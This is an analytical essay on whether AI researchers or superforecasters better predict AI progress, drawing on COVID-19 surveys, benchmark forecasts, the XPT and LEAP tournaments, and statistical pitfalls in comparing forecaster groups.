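COVID-19 was a harder test because small differences in how fast the virus spread led to enormous differences in the number of cases. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public for four predictions about the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). The experts, recruited through social media, were epidemiologists, statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and one virologist.

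| Quantity at the end of 2020 | Experts' median | Most numerate quarter of the public | Whole public | Best later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 30 | 50 | 4.55 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | 11.8 |

The experts were closer on every question, but their advantage was much larger for the death rates than for the number of deaths. Recchia and colleagues suggest that this may be because the experts knew the early scientific estimates of how deadly the virus was. Nobody could look up how many people would die over the next eight months, and on that question even the experts' median forecast was less than half the true figure.

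Each participant also gave ranges that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer, so on average three of the four answers should have fallen inside. The experts were overconfident, but much less so than the public. An average of 1.8 answers fell inside the experts' ranges, compared with 0.7 for the most numerate members of the public and 0.5 for the public as a whole.

These laypeople were not practised forecasters, so the survey can't show how experts compare with superforecasters. McAndrew and Reich's work comes closer. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* describes their weekly surveys of specialists in modelling infectious disease, which began in February 2020. They later collected forecasts from Metaculus too. According to Recchia and colleagues, in early May the experts' median forecast for US COVID-19 deaths by the end of the year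 was 256,000, and the Metaculus median was 197,000. The experts' median was closer to the official count of 379,705. Both groups' 80% ranges contained that number, but the Metaculus range (120,000 to 460,000) was much narrower than the experts' (118,000 to 1.2 million). It isn't obvious which forecast was better, and Metaculus users seem to have beaten the experts on several other COVID-19 questions.

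The modellers' very short-term forecasts were poor when the epidemic was growing fastest. In mid-March, 18 modellers gave a combined 80% range of 10,500 to 81,500 for reported US cases on 29 March, less than two weeks away. The count reached 139,061, higher than any figure 15 of them had given.

More recent work has mostly compared people with models. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (2025) summarises three earlier studies of flu and COVID-19. People tended to predict case numbers better than the models did, but in the two COVID-19 studies the combined models predicted deaths better. Both results held when the researchers counted only self-described experts. This is some evidence that expertise made little difference, though any participant could claim to be an expert.

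### Where specialists have won

*Long range subjective probability* reports that specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. It examines forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. As forecasts looked further ahead, accuracy also fell faster on subjects where specialists had no short-range advantage. Specialists may have done better on nuclear weapons because a weapons programme takes years of technical work, which they can follow, while borders often change after a sudden political collapse. The generalists were not superforecasters, since nobody had identified any by 1997, so stronger generalists might have closed the gap.

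### Is it a contest at all?

Warren Hatch of Good Judgment replied to Leech and Yagudin that most of the research they cited didn't include superforecasters. He also called the choice between superforecasters and experts a false one, and argued that using both as much as possible gives the best results. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so Hatch has a commercial reason to say this, but the disease contest supports him to some extent.

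According to Leech's summary, David Manheim attributes superforecasting skill to intelligence, open-mindedness and caring about getting the answer right. If that is correct, specialists can have it too. Many specialists are intelligent and some are open-minded, but few have much reason to spend an evening deciding whether a probability should be 30% or 40%. Leech and Yagudin suggested that becoming a top forecaster might not be very hard, and that expertise, basic training and a willingness to forecast regularly might be enough, but they gave this only a 33% chance of being true.

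### What to expect about AI

Leech and Yagudin guessed that expertise would help more in machine learning than in the fields these studies covered, because forecasters need to understand things like how performance changes as developers train larger models. They suggested looking for competent machine learning specialists who enjoy forecasting, but were only 40% confident in this advice. The nuclear result gives the advice some support, since AI development also involves long technical projects that specialists can follow. But much of the relevant evidence about AI is public, and a careful generalist can read what the specialists write.

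Before looking at any AI results, we should expect AI researchers and superforecasters to be fairly close on short-run questions, and both to do much better than the public. The researchers' advantage should be largest on questions that depend on technical facts outsiders don't know, as the question of COVID-19's death rate did. We should expect the best forecasters to be AI researchers with forecasting practice.

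If AI progress is as explosive as the early pandemic, both groups will probably also give ranges that are too narrow. It is less clear whether their forecasts will be too high or too low, since experts underestimated COVID-19 but overestimated the 2014 Ebola outbreak.

The difference between the groups may be hard to detect. In the studies with the fairest comparisons, generalists were ahead by 3% and 10%, and the 139 questions in Goldstein's study were not enough to distinguish a 10% advantage from chance.

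## Who has been more accurate on AI capability questions so far?

AI experts have been more accurate than superforecasters on the few AI benchmarks where both groups made formal forecasts and the results are known. But neither group did well, because AI systems improved faster than most of the forecasters expected. Their forecasts have since moved closer together, and by spring 2026 superforecasters expected some milestones sooner than the experts did.

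### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of competition maths problems with free-form answers, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams from secondary-school to postgraduate level. The other two tested whether systems could recognise actions in videos and classify images altered to mislead them. The forecasters came from Hypermind, the company whose forecasters did well in the disease contest, and each question carried $5,000 in prizes.

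The forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, but the best system scored about 68%. They had considered both results extremely unlikely. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than they expected, and progress on altered images was somewhat slower.

The MATH error was so large partly because of bad luck. Google's Minerva model set the new record on 30 June, the last day that counted. The previous record was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the same forecasters had not expected scores above 50% until 2025, so they still underestimated the pace of progress by years.

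Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range forecasters could state, which may have hurt their results on MMLU. The limit can't explain much of the error on MATH, because forecasters without it also missed. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the score would be above 50% even by 2026.

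Steinhardt suspected the typical AI researcher would have done even worse. He had no recorded forecasts to check this against, so he relied on memory. He himself had been surprised by how much progress Hypermind's forecasters expected by 2025. When his research group released MATH, at least one person had told them the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI systems could do.

In July 2022 he published his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th, so both were close to the middle of what he expected. Metaculus users, who had expected slightly more progress, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again gave almost no chance to the MMLU result.

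Steinhardt had a technical reason to think Hypermind's MMLU forecast was too low. He estimated that combining two recent advances should already produce a score of about 74.2%, while Hypermind's median forecast for a year later was 72.5%. A generalist could have made the same calculation, but would have had to know which papers to read. Reviewing his reasoning a year later, Steinhardt found that he had correctly named most of the sources of improvement, but had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data, which raises scores further.

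Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself about equal, followed by the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters and finally Hypermind. The bottom half of this ranking was provisional because XPT participants had forecast scores for 2024 and 2030, which nobody could check in the summer of 2023. Steinhardt instead compared their forecasts with the latest Metaculus forecasts for 2024, since those forecasters had an extra year of information.

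He looked at each XPT group's 95th percentile, the score that the group thought had a 5% chance of being exceeded. Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that the best MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' figure and a 15% chance that it would exceed the AI experts'. For MMLU, the chances were 50% and 30%. If Metaculus was right, both groups were overconfident, the superforecasters more so.

The experts may have been better informed about recent news. Early in the XPT, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva achieved in the summer of 2022. Steinhardt thought that they had missed Minerva's result, while the experts may have heard about it in time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts a lot by the final stage. At least one participant had information that wasn't public. He later said he had declined to answer the MMLU question because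 he had known GPT-4's score for months before its release. If he had answered, the AI experts might have looked better for reasons unrelated to their judgement.

### Hallway opinions and written forecasts

In 2022, Steinhardt thought experts were worse than professional forecasters at predicting benchmarks, based mostly on informal hallway conversations. By 2023 he thought they were better, based on written probabilities from experts who stood to win a little money for being right.

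He suggested two explanations. Experts who choose to enter a forecasting contest may be better at forecasting than those who don't, and people may think harder when they have to write down a number. I expect both to matter. He guessed that effort was an important factor, and became somewhat more optimistic that experts could forecast accurately with a little training and the right incentives.

Most predictions the public hears from AI researchers are closer to offhand remarks than to forecasts made in a study. A researcher who tells a journalist that some ability is decades away loses little if she is wrong, and she may not have thought about it for more than a minute. Experts who make poor offhand predictions may therefore still forecast well in a study, but doing so wouldn't make their offhand remarks reliable.

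The rules for settling the question also matter a lot. In August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run its own code scored 84.3% on MATH, almost 15 points above the June record. The result came too late for that year's question, but the rules would have excluded it anyway because they barred calculators. A forecaster who expected this kind of advance but hadn't read the rules would have done worse than one who hadn't considered it.

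### The XPT's results

The XPT gives a better comparison, because both groups answered the same questions over the same period, from June to October 2022, and the outcomes are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, though *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Some of the experts specialized in other risks, such as nuclear war and pandemics, so considerably fewer than 80 were AI experts.

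Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. They could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The two groups' forecasts therefore weren't independent. If superforecasters learned about AI from the experts, the discussion may have narrowed the final gap between the groups. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

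The Forecasting Research Institute reports how much probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY tests whether AI systems can answer questions about long texts.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
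| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. These results are far from independent, because language models improved faster than expected, and that probably explains most of all four. The evidence in the experts' favour is therefore much weaker than the ratio of about 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying the four results together, and it may not be much stronger than the evidence from a single question.

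The experts' forecasts were also poor. Both groups thought an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 was very unlikely. Their Brier scores for it would be about 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the other group, both worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. A government that relied on the experts would have been only slightly better prepared than one that relied on the other group.

The experts' advantage disappeared over all 38 resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy, with superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy was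 about that expected of a participant at the 3rd percentile.

The experts did no better overall partly because they overestimated progress in climate technology by more than the superforecasters did. The domain experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

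So the experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate. They were more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, but less accurate on climate, where it was slow. Perhaps specialists tend to expect more from the technology they work on than outsiders do. If so, the experts' better forecasts about AI may be due as much to this optimism as to their knowledge. The AI questions alone can't rule this out, but two climate questions are too few to establish it.

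Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat forecasts that simply assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median forecast of all participants may have done slightly better than assuming no change, but it didn't beat the trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. This explanation fits the questions about nuclear weapons better than the one about MATH, where the record rose by more than 40 points in a day, so the result doesn't show that extending the trend would have predicted AI benchmarks well.

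### What LEAP's panelists expected in 2025

LEAP began in June 2025 with a panel of 339 experts, who had seen three years of rapid progress since the XPT. Murphy and colleagues found that experts and superforecasters mostly agreed in the first three surveys. Where they disagreed, the experts tended to expect more progress. Many of the questions are about 2030 or 2040, but some of the forecasts already look much too low.

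One such question was about FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days. The median expert expected the best score to reach 75% by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score rose from 2% to 40.7% over the period covered by a survey of forecasts for 2025. The median forecast in that survey was 40%. Another year of gains that large would bring the score to about 79%, well before 2030. Scores often rise more slowly as they approach 100%, but the experts' forecast allowed five years for the score to reach 75%.

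LEAP's team also asked about the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics of which only one had been solved. *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts and 58 superforecasters responded between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Of the experts, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, and 157 were economists or research staff at think tanks. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The website Aigazine reports that the experts' figure for 2030 was 20%.

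AI helped solve one of the seven about 14 months after the survey. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). He released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Armstrong and Sotala had used a proof of this hypothesis as their example of an event nobody could sensibly date. A forecaster who gave a 20% chance of a solution by the end of 2030, spread evenly over the period, would have given only about a 5% chance of one by November 2026.

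The experts disagreed widely on this question. A quarter of them gave the 2040 version more than an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it less than 30%. If LEAP's team counts the Riemann proof, the more confident quarter will have Brier scores below 0.04 and the less confident quarter will have scores above 0.49. Knowing which experts were in each quarter would have been much more useful than knowing the median to anyone choosing whom to believe. But one event can't show whether the confident experts understood AI better or were just more optimistic.

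In a later survey, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030.

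This error is smaller than it looks. A reader commented under the institute's article that the score came from only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. The best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, which is a real improvement, but the median expert's forecast of 14% for 2026 amounts to about two problems, so it was wrong by only about three.

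### Superforecasters move ahead of the experts

By spring 2026 the usual order had reversed on several questions. The table gives forecasts from LEAP's survey of 20 April to 11 May, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute. The first two rows are about METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI models complete with 80% success. All figures are medians except those in the last row, which are averages on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

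| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when the time horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI's impact by 2040 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters also gave a slightly earlier median date for AGI than the experts did, but they still expected slightly less impact from AI. The impact question is the only one in the table that LEAP's team had also asked in 2025. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap shrank by about half. The reversal on other questions may partly reflect which questions the team asked, although superforecasters clearly became more optimistic about AI's capabilities.

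Superforecasters may have changed their minds more because they respond better to new evidence. But they also started with lower forecasts, so the same evidence should have moved them further if both groups were converging on the same view. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Being willing to revise a forecast is usually good, but someone who keeps raising one that was too low was still wrong at the start.

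The experts' and superforecasters' median forecasts for time horizons were both very probably too low. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Models were improving quickly, and an increase of 24 more minutes over the rest of the year would match the superforecasters' median and exceed the experts'.

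The groups' forecasts for eight-hour tasks will give a clearer comparison. If the time horizon doubled only once a year after May 2026, it would pass eight hours around September 2027, before the superforecasters' median date and more than two years before the experts'. Superforecasters would then have been more accurate than experts on a question about AI capabilities, the opposite of the XPT result.

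### Forecasts have mostly been too low

From 2021 to 2026, experts, superforecasters and the public usually expected less progress on AI benchmarks than occurred, but it is much less clear how the groups rank in accuracy. In 2025, the average LEAP expert gave a 28% chance to the survey's slow scenario, in which AI improves little by 2030, and a 23% chance to its rapid scenario. The slow scenario already looks very unlikely after the mathematical results of 2026.

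When almost every result is higher than expected, the most optimistic group will usually be the most accurate, whether or not it knows more. Someone who knew nothing about AI could have added ten points to Hypermind's 2022 forecasts for MATH and MMLU and been more accurate on both. Questions where progress is disappointing are therefore especially useful for comparing the groups. Forecasters who understand AI should be able to predict which abilities will improve slowly, as robustness to altered images did, while those who are merely optimistic will overestimate progress on them.

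Some of the imbalance comes from the way people write these questions. The best score on a test can't fall, so Hypermind's forecast of 12.7% on MATH could have been at most 5.8 points too high but as much as 87 points too low. Even good forecasters will make their largest errors in the same direction on questions like this. That doesn't excuse forecasters who thought the actual result was nearly impossible, because they could have stated a wider range. People also tend to write questions about benchmarks where companies are working hard to raise their scores, and progress on these is probably faster than on abilities that attract less attention.

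Forecasts about technology in general seem to err in the other direction. The study mentioned earlier covered about a million resolved forecasts on Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), forecasters on these platforms overestimated the probability of events involving technology, military conflicts and international relations, and underestimated the probability of events involving elections.

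Technology covers far more than AI, so this doesn't show that the platforms' AI forecasts were too high, but both findings could be true of AI. Many prediction market questions are about whether a particular company will do something by a particular date, and companies often miss their deadlines. Benchmark questions are about how well the best system will do, so it doesn't matter which company succeeds. Forecasters could easily be too confident that OpenAI will release a certain model by June and still underestimate what the best models will be able to do by December.

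## How much can a comparison between forecaster groups prove?

The experts did better on the XPT's AI questions, and the superforecasters may soon turn out to have done better on LEAP's question about eight-hour tasks. Neither result would settle which group is better at forecasting AI, because both comparisons rest on a few closely related questions and fairly small groups. Researchers' decisions about whom to ask, and what to ask them, can also change which group does better.

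### Fair terms

Researchers first have to decide who counts as an expert. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) analyses data from a geopolitical tournament and relies on participants' ratings of their own expertise. The XPT's organisers recruited specialists in several different risks, so comparing all of its experts with all of its superforecasters on AI would partly measure how much specialists in other fields, such as nuclear risk, know about AI. A narrower definition avoids this but leaves fewer people to compare. Under any definition, a study includes only the experts who agreed to take part.

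Both groups should answer the same questions on the same date, because a few days can matter in AI. METR published its three-hour result three days before LEAP's spring survey closed, so panelists who answered on the last day could know much more about time horizons than those who answered on the first. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a test that compares AI forecasting programs with superforecasters and the public, sets a single due date for everyone.

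Equal effort is harder to arrange. Good Judgment complains in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the superforecasters had to answer many questions quickly and without teammates. About eight forecast each question, while the company would normally assign at least 16. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasters doing well, but the objection is sensible. It also applies to any study that gives busy AI researchers ten minutes and superforecasters a week. Giving both groups equal time shows which one forecasts better for the same effort, but a government choosing whom to consult may care more about how well each group does when working as it usually does.

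Comparing two groups' average or median forecasts unfairly favors the larger group. Suppose each person in both groups has an expected squared error of 0.05, of which 0.01 comes from an error everyone shares and 0.04 from errors independent of everyone else's. The expected squared error of the average forecast is then 0.01 + 0.04/5 = 0.018 for a group of five and 0.01 + 0.04/80 = 0.0105 for a group of 80. The larger group's error is about 42% lower even though its members are no better. Researchers can avoid this by repeatedly drawing samples of the same size from both groups.

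People also skip questions. In the tournament that *Probability aggregation in time-series* analyses, the typical participant answered only a small subset of the 166 questions, and people may choose the ones they find easy. Karger and colleagues required AI programs to answer every question and filled any gaps themselves. They used the crowd's forecast for questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and 50% for the rest. A program that skipped all of the market and forecasting-site questions would therefore do as well on them as the crowd. Filling a gap with 50% can heavily penalize a program when the answer is nearly certain.

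Finally, a comparison needs a simple baseline, or the winner may look more skilled than it is. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed 527 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions, where forecasters usually see a recent market price. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than that price, which a ranking of the 527 would not reveal. For AI benchmarks the obvious baseline is the recent trend, which individual XPT participants failed to beat across all the resolved questions. But researchers have to choose the trend in advance, because lines through the last year and the last five years can give very different forecasts. A new benchmark may have almost no trend to extend.

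### Four results or one?

In the XPT, the experts gave the actual outcomes of the four AI questions about 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Each ratio measures how strongly that result favours the experts. Someone who began by thinking the two groups were equally likely to have the better picture of AI, and then saw only the MATH result, should favour the experts by 2.3 to 1, a probability of about 70%.

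Multiplying all four ratios gives 65 to 1, but this figure is right only if the questions were independent. In that case, the chance of all four outcomes happening together would be about 1 in 500 according to the experts' forecasts and 1 in 32,000 according to the superforecasters'. The 65 to 1 figure is roughly the ratio of those two chances.

But few people in either group would have accepted those odds. Anyone who learned in 2022 that AI would do far better than expected on MATH should also have raised their forecasts for MMLU and the Olympiad. To combine the results correctly, we multiply the ratio for the first result by the ratio for the second given the first, and so on. If news of the MATH result would have brought the two groups into agreement on the other three questions, those questions add no evidence. When all four results reflect one surprise about language models, a typical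 ratio summarizes the evidence reasonably well. The geometric mean of the four ratios is 2.8, so the evidence is closer to 3 to 1.

The right ratio is probably between 3 to 1 and 65 to 1. An Olympiad gold medal requires written proofs, so it could count as a partly separate surprise from the three benchmarks. Treating the benchmarks as one surprise, with a typical ratio of 2.6, and the Olympiad as another gives about 10 to 1. Someone who started at even odds would then be 91% confident in the experts, compared with 75% at 3 to 1 and 98.5% at 65 to 1.

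These calculations treat each group as one person with one set of probabilities, although its members disagreed. They compare the groups only with each other, so they can't show that either forecast well. For a benchmark score, the ratio also depends on whether "the outcome" means that exact score or any score at least as high. The odds are about which group understood language models better in 2022, which is not quite the same as which will forecast AI better next year.

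The XPT's organisers could have removed much of this guesswork by asking for the probability that all four things would happen. Karger and colleagues asked AI programs questions of this kind, requiring a probability for every combination of two events, but left them out of the human surveys because superforecasters' time is expensive.

### How many people does it take?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found "overall performance parity" between superforecasters and experts. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations. If that gap were real, a randomly chosen member of the more accurate group would beat a randomly chosen member of the other about 55% of the time, a small advantage that could still be useful.

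The XPT was much too small to detect a gap of 0.18 standard deviations. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. To detect a gap of *d* standard deviations, each group needs roughly 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² people, where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. With *d* = 0.18, that is about 480 people per group.

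The XPT had fewer than 90 people in each group. With groups of 80 and 89, a study would detect a gap of 0.18 standard deviations only about a fifth of the time, and the gap would have to be about 0.43 for an 80% chance of detection. So the XPT showed that neither group was far ahead, but not that they were equally accurate. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute found that members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. About six people per group would be enough to detect a gap that large.

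To show that two groups forecast equally well, researchers would have to decide beforehand on the largest gap that would be too small to matter, then show that the real gap is almost certainly smaller. With a threshold of 0.2 standard deviations, they would need about 430 people per group, even if the groups were exactly equal.

The same confusion arises with AI forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described several AI programs as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for one of them, from Google DeepMind, was 0.14. If that program and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, about 14% of the time. The result is compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a real difference that the test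 was too weak to detect.

The sample-size formula assumes that the groups are the same size, that their scores are similarly spread out and that each person's score is independent of the others. The comparison is probably weaker for AI, because only some of the XPT's experts specialised in it. Recruiting more people also can't make up for a shortage of questions. A thousand participants could show very precisely which group did better on the XPT's 38 resolved questions, but not which would do better on 38 new ones. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a test that compared an AI forecaster with market prices on 64 questions. The forecaster's developers acknowledged that this was too few to show which was more accurate.

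### Skill or optimism?

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy example to show how one hidden fact can decide who looks skilled. A hidden toss of a fair coin determines whether a long series of later tosses will come up heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. Three forecasters don't know the result of the hidden toss. One always gives heads a probability of 2/3, another 1/3, and the third 1/2, which is the right probability given what they know. The table shows their expected log scores per toss, where higher is better.

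| Forecast for heads | If heads are more common | If tails are more common | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

The forecaster who says 1/2 has the best average score but will almost never win a long contest, because one of the other two will have guessed the hidden toss correctly.

Language models improved quickly between 2021 and 2026, which forecasters could not have known for certain in advance. The XPT's experts may well have had good reasons to expect this, but we can't tell from a run of fast results whether they did or were just habitually optimistic.

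Researchers could better separate knowledge from optimism by asking people to rank several benchmarks by how much the best scores will improve, because expecting faster progress on everything doesn't change the order. Suppose the best scores on two benchmarks turn out to be 70% and 40%. An optimist forecast 60% for both, while a more pessimistic forecaster who knew more about the two tests forecast 45% and 15%. The optimist was closer on both, missing by 10 and 20 points instead of 25 and 25. But the second forecaster correctly expected a 30-point gap between the scores, and the optimist expected none. AI researchers might not do better than others at ranking, since DellaVigna and Pope found that academics lost their advantage over non-experts on that task.

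Paleka and colleagues also recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecasts at the start of each. If people made all of their forecasts in 2022, one surprise in 2023 could affect every answer, even if the questions resolve in different years. With new forecasts, a group that was too pessimistic in the first period can learn from its mistake. If the groups were equally good and the periods independent, a particular group would win five periods in a row only about 3% of the time.

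### When people answer different questions

A raw average favours forecasters who answered easier questions. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger correct for this on ForecastBench with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's score. On the main leaderboard, the estimate for a market question is the squared error of the market's own forecast. If one forecaster averages 0.08 on questions where the market averages 0.05, and another averages 0.20 where the market averages 0.22, the first has the better raw score. But their adjusted scores are +0.03 and −0.02, so the second did better.

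For questions without a market, the researchers fit a statistical model that estimates each forecaster's skill and each question's difficulty together. It can compare two forecasters who answered none of the same questions if other forecasters answered some of each one's questions. The comparison is less certain when there is little such overlap. Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, before many of the AI programs existed. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the Forecasting Research Institute based its claim of parity on a comparison between improving programs and old forecasts from people who mostly worked alone. The institute had already warned that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

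A published score can change even when the forecasts haven't. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although they had made their forecasts two years earlier. ForecastBench scales this index by the average difficulty of all its market questions, and that average had risen.

Difficulty adjustment would have a more serious problem when comparing AI researchers with superforecasters. The statistical model assumes that a question is equally hard for everyone, but the comparison is meant to find out whether AI questions are easier for AI researchers. Suppose that only researchers answer the AI questions, and that they do very well on them but no better than anyone else on other subjects. The model would treat the AI questions as easy, and the researchers' advantage would disappear from the results. The adjustment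 can handle occasional missing answers, but both groups still need to answer many of the same AI questions.

### Does short-run accuracy show whom to trust about 2100?

Many people want to know who forecasts AI well so they can decide whom to believe about its long-term risks. The XPT is little help to them, because the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their views of long-term risk were near zero. When the Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into quarters by accuracy, the most accurate quarter was not consistently more or less worried about risks by 2100 than the least accurate quarter.

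The study found no clear link between participants' short-run accuracy and their long-run beliefs, so giving extra weight to those with the best short-run records would probably not change the group's estimate of the risks very much. There may still be a modest link that the study missed, because accuracy on 38 partly related questions is a noisy measure of skill. Good short-run forecasters might also turn out to be better at forecasting the long run, but nobody can measure that until the long-run questions resolve.

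The XPT also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, which the organisers could score without waiting until 2100. Those who did this best were much less worried about extinction. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters in the top fifth put the risk of human extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for those in the bottom fifth, while the figures for experts were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that people who predict others well probably understand opposing arguments better. But if people assume that others think as they do, and most participants gave low estimates, then someone with a low estimate would predict the others well without understanding their arguments.

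So superforecasters' tournament scores don't prove that AI risk is low, nor do experts' better forecasts on MATH prove that it is high. The reasons each group gives matter more, though they are harder to score. When the XPT's 2030 questions resolve, the institute will be able to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views about the long run. That would be better evidence, but the long-run forecasts would still have 70 years left to run.

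### One question, several meanings

The wording of a question can also make groups appear to disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that framing can move forecasts by 10 to 15 years even when the definition of the milestone stays the same. The gap between LEAP's experts and superforecasters on AGI was only three years. Changing the definition can matter even more. In a 2023 expert survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour.

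LEAP's scenario question, whose wording drew the criticism described earlier, shows how easily this can go wrong. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Murphy and colleagues' report originally presented the experts' average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. They later changed the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose it. The 28% and 23% given earlier as the chances of slow and rapid progress are therefore the percentages of panelists expected to choose those scenarios.

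For example, a panelist might think there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expect 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. Under the squared-error rule that LEAP used, her best answer is the expected share, 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%. If LEAP had scored answers by absolute error, her best answer would have been 15%. Neither number is her 20% chance of rapid progress. Another panelist might hold the same view of AI but expect nobody to choose the rapid scenario if it doesn't happen, so his best answer under LEAP's rule would be 18%. The two would seem to disagree about AI, although they only disagree about how the panel would choose.

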